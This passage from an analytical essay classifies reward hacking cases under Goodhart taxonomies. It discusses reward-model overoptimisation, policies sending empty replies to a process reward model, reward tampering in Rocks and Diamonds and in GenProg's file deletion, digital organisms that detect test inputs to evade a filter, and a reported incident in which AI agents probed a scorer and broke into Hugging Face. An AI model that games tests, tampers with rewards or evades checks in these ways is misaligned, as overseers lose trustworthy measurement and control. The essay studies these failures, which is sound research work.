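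The more common precaution is to penalize the policy's KL divergence from the initial policy. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that this penalty worked like stopping training early, because the gold score at any given KL divergence was the same with or without it. This result may be sensitive to the training settings, as the paper cautions.

All of this is an interpretation of the shape of two curves. Gao and colleagues did not, for example, add noise to the labels to see whether only the regressional part grew. They also use "causal" differently from Manheim and Garrabrant. They call causal Goodhart a generalisation of the regressional kind and apply the term to selecting on a feature that is only correlated with quality. Under Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions, reinforcement learning can produce a causal effect because it changes how the answers come about, but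 best-of-n sampling can't because it only picks among answers that already exist.

Comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n at equal proxy scores might therefore reveal a causal part of the shortfall. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning had the larger shortfall at first but later reached a higher gold peak. These results do not clearly show that intervention did extra damage.

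### Answer length

Optimised language models often write too much, and Gao and colleagues had seen this in other experiments. They use answer length to illustrate both extremal and causal Goodhart.

In the extremal version of length bias, longer answers are better throughout the training data, so the reward model learns that longer is always better, which stops being true beyond some length. In the causal version, length and quality share a cause, such as how informative an answer is. The reward model rewards length, and the policy produces longer answers that contain no more information. There could also be a regressional version, in which length is unrelated to quality and the reward model has picked it up as noise.

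The extremal version might show itself as a bend in the curve, but the other two can produce identical data. Here is an example in which all the ingredients are independent and standard normal:

- **Noise:** an answer has a quality and an unrelated length, and the reward model adds them up. G is the quality, and M is quality plus length.
- **Shared cause:** an answer has some information and some padding, and both make it longer. G is the information, and the reward model looks only at length, so M is information plus padding.

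In both versions, M is G plus an independent standard normal quantity, as in the earlier regressional example, so best-of-n sampling gives identical results for both. Reinforcement learning doesn't distinguish them either, because a policy that learns to add empty sentences raises M and leaves G unchanged in both versions.

Measuring answer length as well as the gold and proxy scores would help distinguish regressional from causal cases. Before optimisation, the correlation between length and quality is zero in the first version and about 0.71 in the second. Researchers could also cut the padding from answers without removing information, and see whether the remaining length still predicts quality. A sorter who has only the curves of gold and proxy scores has neither kind of evidence, and should write "regressional or causal".

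More recent work has not settled on a label. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes wordiness as a trait that correlates with high scores but has no causal connection to success at the task. It explains reward hacking in general by saying that strong optimisation pushes policies into regions that the evaluator's training data covers thinly. The first description sounds causal and the second extremal. The survey classifies reward hacking into four levels, depending on whether the policy exploits surface features, shortcuts in reasoning, the evaluator or the environment. It puts wordiness at the first level, but that doesn't show which of the three versions is true.

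### When noise alone is ruinous

Gao and colleagues' argument for an extremal effect depends on the gold score falling. But in the theorem by Kwa and colleagues, heavy-tailed, independent noise can also make the score fall back to its unoptimised average. Such a case is regressional by its formula but looks extremal if only the curve is available.

They also show that a KL penalty may not help. Suppose the probability of an error greater than t is 1/t³. A policy could give ordinary answers 99.9 per cent of the time and answers with an error above 10,000 the rest of the time. Those errors average 15,000, so the average reward rises by about 15, even though the answers are no better than before. The KL divergence is only about 0.02 nats, compared with 5.91 for best-of-1,000.

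This probably isn't what happened to Gao and colleagues' models. Kwa and colleagues looked at the scores of two open reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails, though one set of plots was ambiguous. With light tails and error independent of the goal, the goal should keep rising. They think the gold scores fell because the error depended on the goal, since answers chosen for a high error may have features that people actively dislike. An error that depends on the answer's features belongs to the extremal model, so this explanation agrees with Gao and colleagues' label for β. Kwa and colleagues also mention that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the open ones.

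How low the gold score falls could help show whether independent error is the whole explanation, because such error can't push the score below its unoptimised average. Under the best-of-n formula, the score falls without limit as d grows, so if the formula held at large enough d, there would have to be another cause. With the invented values, though, the score returns to its unoptimised average of zero only at d = 4, which takes about 24 million answers per prompt.

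Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence. They write the proxy as the goal plus an error and study how the goal changes as selection gets ever harder. They call the effect benign if the goal keeps growing even though its correlation with the proxy vanishes, weak if the goal stays below some limit short of its maximum, and strong if the goal falls to its minimum.

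When goal and error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, the effect is benign even if the two are correlated. For large thresholds m,

E[G | M > m] ≈ m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c),

where a is the variance of the goal, b that of the error and c their covariance. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and no covariance, the goal rises by about 0.67 for each extra point of threshold. A covariance of 0.5 reduces this to 0.6, and a covariance of −0.5 raises it to 1. So dependence on its own need not do much harm.

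In the second example, the error has a heavy tail and depends on the goal. The goal is never negative and averages 1, and large errors occur mainly where the goal is close to zero. If the smallest possible error is 1 and the probability of an error above x is 1/x², evaluating the formulas numerically gives an average goal of 1 without selection and about 1.8 when only options with a proxy value above 4 are kept. At a threshold of 10, the average is about 0.14, and it approaches zero as the threshold rises further. With a lighter tail, the average goal is even smaller at very high thresholds.

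The curve rises and falls like Gao and colleagues' curves, although nobody intervened and no rule changed at any boundary. The regressional model doesn't cover noise that depends on the goal, so the nearest label is "extremal, by model insufficiency". That label fits imperfectly, because the error is still random and only its distribution depends on the goal. A reader can conclude from such a curve that the proxy failed under hard selection, but would have to examine the errors to choose between regressional and extremal.

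### Process reward models and judges in 2026

Later experiments have looked more closely at what the optimised answers contain. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model (1.5 billion parameters) on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The only reward came from a process reward model, which scores each step of a piece of reasoning instead of only the final answer. They then repeated the training with a second process reward model.

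With the first reward model, Skywork, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy never got above 3 to 4 per cent. With the second, Qwen, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to zero.

In the Qwen run, the policy ended up giving the same one-sentence reply every time, saying that it would solve the problem step by step. The reward for a solution was the score of its worst step, and a sentence without mathematics contains no wrong step. In a complete solution, the absence of errors means that the answer is right. This doesn't hold for a reply that never attempts the problem, so this is extremal Goodhart, by regime change. Random replies from the untrained model might also include a few empty ones with high scores, which would be evidence against a causal label.

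Skywork is harder to sort. To find out what the policy had learned, Tiwari and colleagues used another language model to rephrase the policy's solutions without changing the mathematics. On new problems, the untrained policy averaged a reward of 0.246 and the trained one 0.641. After rephrasing, the trained policy's reward fell to 0.472. Style therefore accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gained, or 43 per cent.

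Rephrasing intervenes on style alone, which provides the kind of evidence missing for answer length. The result suggests that part of the reward came from a style that normally accompanies good reasoning, and that the policy had learned to produce this style independently of the reasoning. That would be causal Goodhart with a shared cause. But in a separate test, rephrasing ordinary solutions changed their scores by only 0.02 on average. If style matters little for ordinary solutions and a lot for optimised ones, the relationship between style and score has changed outside the ordinary region, and the case looks like extremal Goodhart. The separate test used a larger version of Skywork, so the comparison is only suggestive. Adding or removing words also made little difference in that test, so not all reward models are biased towards length.

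The policy could solve almost none of the problems at the start, so reward and accuracy never rose together. The experiment shows that the reward could rise without any improvement, but it can't show that the proxy worked for this policy and then stopped working.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) describes a case with a better-documented ordinary region. A language model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and a second language model, prompted with written criteria rather than trained as a reward model, judged how complete the notes were. The judge gave too much credit to notes with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure that nobody had mentioned. Before training, only 1.6 per cent of the first model's notes had three or more invented vital signs.

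The researchers revised the judge's criteria using eight labelled notes from the untrained model, then trained the model against the revised judge. The share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose to 19.8 per cent, and quality fell from 0.651 to 0.563 on a scale from 0 to 1. A stronger language model, not physicians, supplied the labels and quality ratings. This is extremal Goodhart by model insufficiency, since the error already occurred in the ordinary region, but rarely. A random sample of eight notes from that region has only about a 12 per cent chance of including at least one with three or more inventions.

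When they instead chose the eight notes from those a model optimised against the original judge would write, with extra weight on rare outputs, the share ended at 1.0 per cent and quality at 0.658. This resembles Singh and colleagues' questions to the robot's user, which also seek labels for the behaviour the optimiser is moving towards rather than the system's usual behaviour.

Their other experiment looks similar but belongs under "bad proxy". A user states a wrong answer to a trivia question, the language model can either agree or give the right answer, and the judge is instructed to reward agreement. The untrained model was wrong 3.1 per cent of the time, and optimising for the judge's approval raised this to 37.7 per cent. Because the user is always wrong, the judge's approval never indicated a correct answer.

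## Whether an exploiting policy counts as an adversary

The rule for a first sorting reserves the adversarial label for parties who already wanted something before the regulator's proxy existed, so no trained policy has received that label so far. Someone could reasonably reject this rule, because a language model that learns to send empty replies to its grader looks a lot like an employee who games a bonus scheme, and the employee would count as adversarial.

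### Two descriptions of one exploit

In one description of the boat race, the designer is the only optimiser. The training program tries out policies, moves towards those that score well, and ends up with one that circles in a lagoon. The case is extremal because the policy is simply a state with a high M and a low G, like Robert Wadlow when height is the metric for basketball ability.

In the other description, the designer offers points and the policy responds to the offer, like the people who supposedly bred cobras for the bounty. The case is then adversarial, because the policy is a second party whose goal is points, while the designer's goal is racing.

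Manheim and Garrabrant's equation for cobra effects, G_after = G_before + M_R, helps to show how far the two descriptions really differ. Cobra breeders had plenty of interests before the bounty, so for them G_before is substantial. A network that starts from random weights has no goal that anybody could identify. If we set G_before to zero, the equation becomes

G_after = M_R,

and the agent's goal is exactly the quantity that the training program maximises. The two descriptions then predict the same behaviour, and watching the boat can't favour one over the other.

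They differ when the policy has an earlier goal, so that G_before is not zero. Suppose a policy can reach one outcome that scores 10, or another that scores 9 and also adds 3 toward an earlier goal. Without the earlier goal, the policy takes the first. With it, the policy takes the second, because its total value is 12 rather than 10. A designer who saw this choice and knew that the policy could have reached the first outcome would have some evidence of a second goal. Further training on the score would tend to remove the preference, unless the policy behaved differently when it could tell that it was in training.

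Another weakness of the comparison with a bounty is that a bounty works because people value money and choose to earn it, whereas training on a reward changes a policy's weights whether or not the policy values anything. For simple agents, this is a reason to prefer the first description. Language models are a harder case because they already have tendencies from learning on a huge amount of human text before anyone trains them on a reward. It is unclear whether these tendencies amount to a goal, but setting G_before to zero is less safe for a language model than it was for the boat.

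### What the sources require

Garrabrant's original definition of adversarial Goodhart involves an agent that has a different goal from the designer and knows which proxy the designer is optimising. Their goals conflict because both depend on the same resources, so the agent has a reason to make high proxy values coincide with what it wants. One of his AI examples is a system that behaves well during training because it is not yet powerful enough to take over. Few documented cases of specification gaming come close to meeting this definition.

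Manheim and Garrabrant require knowledge for adversarial misalignment but not for cobra effects, which need only an incentive that changes the agent's goal. If a training reward counts as such an incentive, almost every trained agent that exploits its reward qualifies as a cobra effect. Cases where the agent only pushes the proxy into an extreme region would be non-causal cobra effects, so the boat race would be both extremal and adversarial. Most of the catalogue would also count as adversarial, so the label would not help distinguish the entries.

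Gao and colleagues define adversarial Goodhart by what the policy does, and say it occurs when the policy "actively manipulates the proxy". They judged their own language models too weak to do this but thought it entirely plausible that later systems would, in which case their fitted curves might no longer hold. They don't define active manipulation, so it is unclear whether the term covers the robot hand that hid an object from its human judges. The hand changed what the judges saw, but presumably without any plan to deceive them.

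In *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law*, Krakovna and Kumar describe an adversary as an agent that has a different goal and exploits the proxy to pursue it. They file the boat race under extremal Goodhart, so they evidently don't think that exploiting a reward is enough to make a policy an adversary. They also say that an adversary can use any of the other three effects, so it is odd to list "adversarial" as an alternative to them.

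Manheim (2018) gives the strictest wording in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*. In his "adversarial optimization", a victim doesn't fully understand how an opponent can influence the system, and the opponent uses a model of the victim to select intentionally for cases where the victim's own model does badly. Manheim cites Krakovna's list as a source of single-agent failures, including simulator bugs, the flipped Lego block and the repair program that deleted the file it would be compared with. So Manheim, who co-defined cobra effects, did not read the list as a collection of them.

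At the other extreme, an account of reward hacking can leave the agent out. Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, sees a consensus in the earlier literature that the gap between proxy and goal is "a property of the proxy, not the optimizer's intent". Akhbari then traces each documented hack to a protection that the evaluator lacked, such as a barrier between the agent and the test answers. This is a sensible way to repair an evaluator, but a designer can't tell from it whether the same agents will get around the repair.

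### Does the category add anything?

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* at first objects to the breadth of the adversarial category and its lack of a statistical definition, but ultimately keeps the category and divides it further. One proposed division separates rewards whose maximum is in the wrong place from rewards that only point the wrong way locally. For example, an agent meant to navigate a room learned to walk out of bounds because this ended the episode before it could collect more penalties. But both kinds of error concern the shape of the reward, and a designer could make either one whether or not the policy counts as an agent.

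Manheim's paper claims that multi-agent failures are really single-agent ones, and its definition supports this. It defines a multi-agent failure as one where an agent's behaviour harms its own outcome because of what other agents do. This adds no fifth mechanism to the four categories, because the harm arises either when the agent's objective no longer matches its goal, as in the regressional and extremal cases, or when the relationship between its actions, the metric and the goal has changed, as in the causal case.

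A simplified version of his first adversarial model shows this. Suppose a buyer picks the best-looking of 1,000 designs, as in the earlier regressional example. The winner scores about 4.58 and is worth about 2.29. Now suppose a rival who wants the buyer to choose badly can't change the quality of the designs, but can arrange for the buyer to see only designs that are hard to measure, with an error three times as large. The winner then scores about 10.2 and is worth about 1.0. A faulty measuring instrument with the same error would produce the same numbers.

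The critic is right that the adversarial category has no statistical signature of its own, and Manheim is right that its effects reduce to those of the other categories. But the adversarial case differs once the buyer replaces the faulty instrument. Without a rival, the replacement solves the problem, whereas a rival can look for designs that the new instrument measures badly.

Quantilisers, the standard remedy for extremal cases, also work less well against an opponent. Manheim says that they can help to prevent accidental over-optimisation but are no defence against an exploitative agent. Suppose a quantiliser picks at random from the top 100 of 1,000 entries. If one of those 100 is an accidental exploit, the chance of picking it is 1 per cent. If an opponent wrote 50 of the 1,000 entries and got them all into the top 100, the chance of picking one of the opponent's entries is 50 per cent.

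A case can involve several agents without being adversarial. In what Manheim calls accidental steering, agents jointly push a system further than any of them expected. If a metric stops tracking the goal above 10, and three agents each raise it by 4 from zero, no single agent causes the failure and none needs to intend it. He mentions two simple pricing bots on Amazon whose interaction drove the price of a biology book to tens of millions of dollars. This is a case of extremal Goodhart, and neither bot is an adversary.

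### An agent with no model of its designer

The boat agent learned from the game and its score. Nothing in its training gave it a reason to represent OpenAI or OpenAI's hopes, so it doesn't meet the knowledge and intention requirements for an adversary. It also had no identifiable goal before training. It doesn't fit Gao and colleagues' wording either, because it earned points by the game's rules and manipulated nothing. Only the cobra effect applies, and that requires treating the reward as an incentive.

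If OpenAI had changed the scoring after training so that the targets in the lagoon were worth nothing, the boat would presumably have kept circling until it was trained again. The exploit came from OpenAI's own optimisation, and the finished policy could not search for another.

### Organisms that passed a test

A case from Lehman and colleagues' collection is harder to classify. Charles Ofria worked with digital organisms, small self-copying programs that compete inside a computer. Organisms that performed certain tasks could run their code faster and so replicate faster. Ofria wanted to study how organisms withstand harmful mutations, separately from these gains in speed, so he tried to remove every mutation that raised the replication rate. The system stopped at each new mutation and ran the mutant by itself in a separate test environment to see how fast it copied itself. It deleted any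 mutant that beat its parent's rate.

Replication rates stayed level at first, as Ofria expected, and then started to rise. He discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop replicating, so they looked harmless in the test and replicated quickly everywhere else.

Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but rates continued to rise, because organisms now performed the tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of looking slow in the test. If it passed, it kept its advantage, and its unmutated descendants would not be tested, because the system tested only new mutants. Suppose ordinary organisms double every hour and the faster mutants every 50 minutes. Half of the mutants die in the test, but after five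 hours the survivors have doubled six times and the ordinary organisms five, so the mutants have made up the loss.

Here the proxy is the replication rate in the test, and the goal is to keep replication from speeding up in the normal environment. Ofria's filter removed mutants that replicated quickly in the test, but competition among the organisms favoured those that replicated quickly in the normal environment. This second selection pressure existed before the filter and worked against it. When Ofria changed the test, the population evolved another way past it, although nobody had trained it to do so.

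The mechanism also changed from causal to regressional. The first exploit is causal because an organism that halts when it detects the test inputs sets its test reading without changing how fast it replicates elsewhere. The second is regressional because each test takes one noisy reading, and an organism whose behaviour varies can benefit from a lucky one, much as the rival's hard-to-measure designs can. Changing the inputs stopped the first exploit but still allowed the second. Ofria eventually succeeded by tracking replication rates along each lineage and eliminating, in real time, any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

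The organisms did not understand any of this. Lehman and colleagues point out that evolution lacks "the foresight and intentionality of human creativity", so the case fails any criterion that requires an opponent to know or intend something. But Manheim allows models of an opponent to be implicit, and a response to the test's particular inputs is arguably a crude implicit model of the tester. If the label "adversarial" is meant to warn a designer that a repaired proxy may fail again, it fits the organisms better than the boat.

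### Agents that studied their scorer

Language-model agents provide better evidence about what an exploiting policy knows, because they write out some of their reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents during a test of their cybersecurity skills. Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, conducted the investigation with a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

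The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, written before METR's findings, says that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the benchmark. According to Shivam's later account, *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, the agents were at first trying to get round the automated scoring system, and many believed that their tasks were impossible. Some ran experiments to extract information about the scorer, and some tried to make it accept invalid solutions. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the attack on Hugging Face became part of this research into the scorer.

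The difference in motive affects which mechanism applies. A stolen solution is causal through an intermediary, because a right answer reaches the scorer without the skill that normally produces it. An invalid solution that fools the scorer could be extremal if it is unlike anything the scorer was built to judge. It would be causal if the agents had altered what the scorer reads or reports.

Either way, the agents knew about the proxy. Running experiments on a scorer to find out what it accepts also seems to be active manipulation in Gao and colleagues' sense, or at least an attempt at it. An evaluation normally measures a model without training it, so the agents must have done much of the searching for exploits during their own runs. Earlier training may have contributed, since Shivam reports that agents were already leaving each other notes in training runs in May.

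It is harder to say whether the agents had a goal other than the proxy. An agent whose only goal is to pass will also probe the scorer, so probing can be just G_after = M_R pursued with more skill. The best hint of another goal is that some agents gave up their own attempts for the group. Mother Jones describes one whose written reasoning included the line "We should obey collective". The agent stalled at first, then was apparently persuaded to try an experiment that would make its own attempt fail.

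An agent that cared only about its own score would normally refuse to sacrifice its attempt. But if the agent that made the sacrifice believed its task was impossible, it had little to lose, so its choice is weaker evidence of a separate goal than if it had been on course to pass.

Mother Jones reports that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the hacks, because they did not have time to read the logs by hand. They found such agents unreliable for this kind of work. They noticed no specific lies in Sol's analysis but were not confident that they would have caught any. Even when the reader is trustworthy, a model's written reasoning is an imperfect record of why it acted.

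The incident was not isolated. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some invented results, and some tried to cover their tracks. Covering tracks suggests that an agent has a model of its overseer, since it acts as though somebody might look for them. Akhbari cites a separate METR dataset from 2025 with 103 examples of advanced models bypassing or ignoring task constraints without being prompted to. These counts establish that the behaviour happens, but provide little evidence of what the models were ultimately aiming at.

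Language-model agents, like Ofria's organisms, can use more than one mechanism. Akhbari describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weak model's labels. Some agents ran a method many times with different random seeds and shared only the best result. This is regressional Goodhart, because the best of 20 runs will on average be about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean even if the method is worthless. Others submitted both possible labels for a test example and inferred the right one from which submission scored higher. This is causal Goodhart through an intermediary, because the right answers no longer depended on a good training method.

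The sources' requirements give quite different verdicts on the three main cases:

| Requirement | Boat agent | Digital organisms | Hugging Face agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different goal, and knowledge of the proxy (Garrabrant) | No | Goal yes, knowledge no | Knowledge yes, goal unclear |
| An incentive that reshapes the goal (Manheim and Garrabrant, cobra effects) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Active manipulation of the proxy (Gao and colleagues) | No | In effect | Yes |
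| Intentional use of a model of the victim (Manheim) | No | Implicit model, no intention | Probably |

The organisms' "goal" means only what competition among them favoured. They were already under pressure to replicate, and Ofria's filter added pressure to pass the test, so the cobra effect applies to them.

### Recording the agent separately

The simplest solution is probably to stop treating "adversarial" as an alternative to the other three categories, though none of these sources proposes exactly this. A sorter can record whether the mechanism is regressional, extremal or causal, and then record separately whether an agent was involved. People who disagree about the boat race could then agree on the mechanism and argue only about whether an agent was involved.

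The second entry needs a test that doesn't depend on a theory of minds. The earlier check was whether anyone would act differently under a new proxy, which is awkward to apply to trained policies because they do change after retraining. In a better test, the designer changes the proxy and does no further training. If the behaviour adapts anyway, something other than the designer's own optimisation is causing the change. The boat would probably fail this test. Ofria's organisms passed it when he changed the inputs. An agent that can run experiments on a scorer would probably pass too, perhaps within a single run.

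Adapting to a new proxy doesn't prove that an agent has a goal of its own, since an obedient assistant also adapts when its instructions change. The entry should therefore say what evidence there is of a goal other than the proxy. If the agent adapts and its separate goal works against the designer's, "adversarial" is a fair description. For the three cases, the verdicts might read:

- **Boat race:** "Extremal, by regime change. No agent: the exploit came from the designer's training program."
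- **Digital organisms:** "Causal with fixed test inputs, regressional with random ones. Agent present: the population adapted to a new test, and selection for fast replication came before the filter."
- **Hugging Face agents:** "Causal if they used stolen solutions, otherwise undecided. Agent present: they investigated the scorer during their runs. A goal beyond passing is possible but not established."

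The second entry affects which remedies are worth trying. Keeping the proxy secret, the usual suggestion for adversarial cases, would not stop the boat from exploiting its score, because the training program has to use the score whether or not the policy knows about it. Making the inputs less predictable helped Ofria but blocked only one exploit. Secrecy may only slow down agents that can investigate their scorer, so the designer also has to limit what they can learn by experiment.

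One objection is that the whole process is still selection by the designer, because the designer's training produced the searching agent. Training did produce the agent, and changing the training may be the best fix, but the agent's own search is still real. Evolution likewise produced human beings, but that doesn't make cobra breeding a case of natural selection. Another objection is that adaptability comes in degrees. A policy with some memory may adjust a little within an episode, so a sorter will have to describe how much it adjusts.

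Few published cases include the test. For older game and simulator cases, "no agent" is a reasonable default, since those policies usually could not search after training. For language models, it is better to leave the entry open until someone has checked. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigators to have access to the models involved in serious incidents and to their training data, to establish what "motives" drove the behaviour and how training produced them. With that access, they could test the same model against a changed scorer.

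## Reward tampering and other cases that fit no category well

In the boat race and most of the other cases so far, the exploit didn't change the proxy. In reward tampering, the agent changes the process that produces its reward, so it is less clear which proxy to compare with the goal. A few other well-known cases are hard to categorize for different reasons, such as a proxy that never tracked the goal.

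### Changing the reward function or its inputs

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes a reward process with up to three parts. A reward function turns information about the situation into a number, sensors supply the information, and the user may have a way to correct the function.

In reward function tampering, the agent interferes with the reward function, for example by rewriting its code or corrupting the feedback that trains it. A real example is a 1954 experiment in which rats pressed a button to stimulate their brains' pleasure centre, and forgot to eat and sleep. In input tampering, the agent leaves the function alone but gives it false information. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, appears to have arrived, and stops driving.

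Some influence on the reward process is harmless. For example, a robot that turns its head changes what its camera shows, but this is not tampering. The definitions of tampering therefore depend on what the designer assumed. The user expects the reward function to end up matching the intended one as long as certain conditions hold, and an agent tampers with the function if it makes one of those conditions fail. It tampers with the inputs if it changes how they relate to the task more than the designer allowed for.

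Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with Rocks and Diamonds, a small grid world in which an agent pushes objects into a goal area. The user wants diamonds there and no rocks. The reward is

M = a × (diamonds in the goal area) + b × (rocks in the goal area),

where a and b are switches that can each be 1 or −1. The right settings are a = 1 and b = −1, but the switches start the wrong way round. If the agent crosses the user's square, the user corrects them. If the agent steps on a switch, the switch flips. The conditions are that the agent does not walk around the user and does not step on the switches.

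Suppose there are one diamond and two rocks, and all three fit in the goal area.

| Plan | Reward received | Score under the starting settings | Intended score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit the user, deliver the diamond | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Avoid the user, deliver both rocks | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Flip the diamond switch, deliver everything | 3 | 1 | −1 |

An ordinary reward-maximising agent chooses the last plan. The second plan also counts as tampering, even though the agent touches no switch, because the agent avoids the user who would have corrected the settings.

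In the version with input tampering, the agent and the reward function both receive a view of only four squares near the agent, and the reward depends on how many diamonds appear in the latest view of the goal area. The agent can add fake diamonds to its view, like pictures taped to a camera lens. If it fills all four squares with fakes and walks to the goal area, the reward function counts four diamonds even though none are there.

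### GenProg's three exploits

The program-repair system GenProg produced the catalogue's best-known real case of tampering and two exploits that involve no tampering. GenProg evolves patches for faulty programs, breeding from those that do best on a set of tests. In the exploit described earlier, it "repaired" a sorting program by making it return an empty list, which the tests accepted as sorted.

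In another experiment that Lehman and colleagues describe, the score measured how closely a program's output matched the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly got perfect scores, although they were clearly still broken. One program had deleted the target files when it ran, which caused the scoring code to give a perfect score to that program and all its peers. In a third project, the researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, to prevent runaway computations. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which takes no processor time.

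The empty list and the sleeping programs are both cases of extremal Goodhart by regime change. Output in the right order is a good sign of a working sort as long as it still contains all the numbers, and low processor use is a good sign that a program will finish soon as long as the program is doing something. People wrote the tests with human coders in mind, so patches by human coders are a reasonable choice for the ordinary region.

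The case of the deleted files differs from the sorting case, although both programs output almost nothing. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, the solution in the deleted-files case was to delete the trusted output and "output nothing". The sorting tests accepted an empty list without being changed, but an empty output would presumably have scored badly against the target files. The program got its perfect score only because it deleted the files that the scoring code was supposed to compare its output with.

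It is debatable which kind of tampering this was. The target files look like inputs because the scoring code read them. But they held the standard for judging a program, not information about how the program had performed, so they worked more like the switches in Rocks and Diamonds. Everitt and colleagues accept that such questions depend on interpretation. They point out that a standard mathematical description of an environment is not enough to identify reward function tampering, because someone first has to decide which part of the environment is the reward function.

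The peers of the program that deleted the files also got perfect scores, though they had not tampered with anything. Before the deletion, a higher score presumably meant a better program. Afterwards, many programs had the same perfect score regardless of how good they were. This is one of the most literal collapses of the relationship between proxy and goal in the catalogue. A sorter should label the deletion itself, because most of the programs with perfect scores had done nothing that needed a label.

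### The argument for a causal label

The causal label for tampering in *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart’s Law* rests on the structure of cases like Rocks and Diamonds:

diamonds delivered → reward ← switches.

The designer wants the agent to raise the reward by delivering diamonds, but the agent can also raise it by using the switches. If an agent overwrote the number that records its reward, the case would match Manheim and Garrabrant's metric manipulation. The fake diamonds are closer to their intermediary case, because the view lies on the path from the diamonds to the reward.

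Choosing among finished programs by their scores on a fixed test can't produce a causal failure. GenProg chose among programs, but its failure was causal because the test was not fixed. Each program ran where it could delete the target files, so it could intervene while being measured. If the researchers had run the candidates on one computer and compared the outputs on another, they could have selected just as hard without this exploit.

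Everitt and colleagues look for remedies for reward tampering by diagramming the possible paths from an agent's actions to its reward. An arrow means only that one thing may affect another, so the diagram can show that an agent has no reason to tamper, but not that it has one.

One of their remedies is for the agent to judge its plans by its current reward function. It then gains nothing by flipping a switch, because it evaluates future deliveries at the current settings. In the table, it chooses by the middle column of scores, where delivering both rocks scores highest. Everitt and colleagues find that such an agent still avoids the user if it takes into account how a new reward function would change its later behaviour, since it can foresee that a correction would make it stop collecting rocks. If it ignores this, it has no reason to avoid the user or step on the switches, and it ends up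 gathering diamonds as intended.

### Objections to the causal label

Manheim and Garrabrant describe metric manipulation as the regulator changing the metric, so they would treat Rocks and Diamonds, where the agent changes it, as a different case. If the agent changes the metric because the regulator's incentive changed the agent's goal, the case becomes a normal cobra effect.

But the normal cobra effect has the same structure as tampering, and Manheim and Garrabrant call it "a form of causal Goodhart using metric manipulation". So the objection is about who acted, and the mechanism is still causal. For GenProg, the separate entry for agents would be "no agent", because the researchers' search produced the program that deleted the files, and that program could not look for another exploit by itself.

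A second objection is that the agent replaces the proxy instead of over-optimising it. The table gives this some support, because flipping the diamond switch and delivering everything scores only 1 under the starting settings, less than delivering the rocks alone. So if the proxy is the formula the designer installed, the agent did not maximise it.

If the proxy is the number that reaches the agent, the comparison looks more familiar. Tampering raises that number from 1, the result of visiting the user, to 3, and lowers the intended score from 1 to −1. This reading is more useful for trained systems, because training responds to the number that arrives, whatever its source. But in Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest models, the proxy is one fixed measure of the possible states, and tampering breaks that assumption. Anyone who classifies tampering as "causal" should therefore state that the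 proxy is the reward received.

Garrabrant wrote in 2017 that he could not think of a good AI example of causal Goodhart. He thought that most AI systems did not act in environments where it would be a problem, and that those that did could easily avoid the error. The human examples he could think of sounded silly, such as eating caviar to become rich. Someone who does that wants to be rich but misunderstands what causes wealth. A tampering agent need not misunderstand anything, because tampering gives it what training rewards.

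This is a fair objection to using the 2017 version of the category for tampering. It is weaker against the 2018 version, which also covers causal effects that involve no mistake about causes, as in the windmill example.

### Is tampering different from gaming?

Researchers also disagree about whether tampering is a separate kind of failure. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) divides reward hacking into reward gaming and reward tampering. In reward gaming, the agent exploits a reward function that wrongly gives a high reward to undesired behaviour. In reward tampering, the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward. It might alter the feedback that trains a reward model, the observations the model uses, the model's code, or the memory that holds the result. The paper separates the two because they may need different solutions. A more accurate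 reward model can in principle solve gaming, whereas tampering may require better protection for the software, hardware and feedback.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) treat tampering as a special case of hacking. Their definition, like the one given earlier for simulators, requires only that the proxy and the goal rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, regardless of how the higher proxy value came about. Visiting the user and flipping the switch are such a pair, since visiting receives a reward of 1 and has an intended score of 1, while flipping receives 3 and has an intended score of −1. Skalse and colleagues add that a reward function could in principle prohibit all tampering if the description of the situation includes the effects of tampering, and they call the distinction between gaming and tampering "somewhat imprecise".

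To distinguish tampering from gaming, Leike and colleagues must assume that someone can say where the reward process ends and the rest of the world begins. This is easy when the reward is a number in a computer's memory, but harder when it depends on people. Everitt and colleagues mention a hypothesis that social media algorithms influence their users' emotions to get more "likes". That would be tampering if the users' emotions are part of the reward process, and gaming if they are part of the world in which the algorithm is supposed to act.

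Everitt and colleagues also have trouble with this boundary. They exclude gaming from their definition of tampering but later describe input tampering as a kind of gaming in which the agent fools the reward function.

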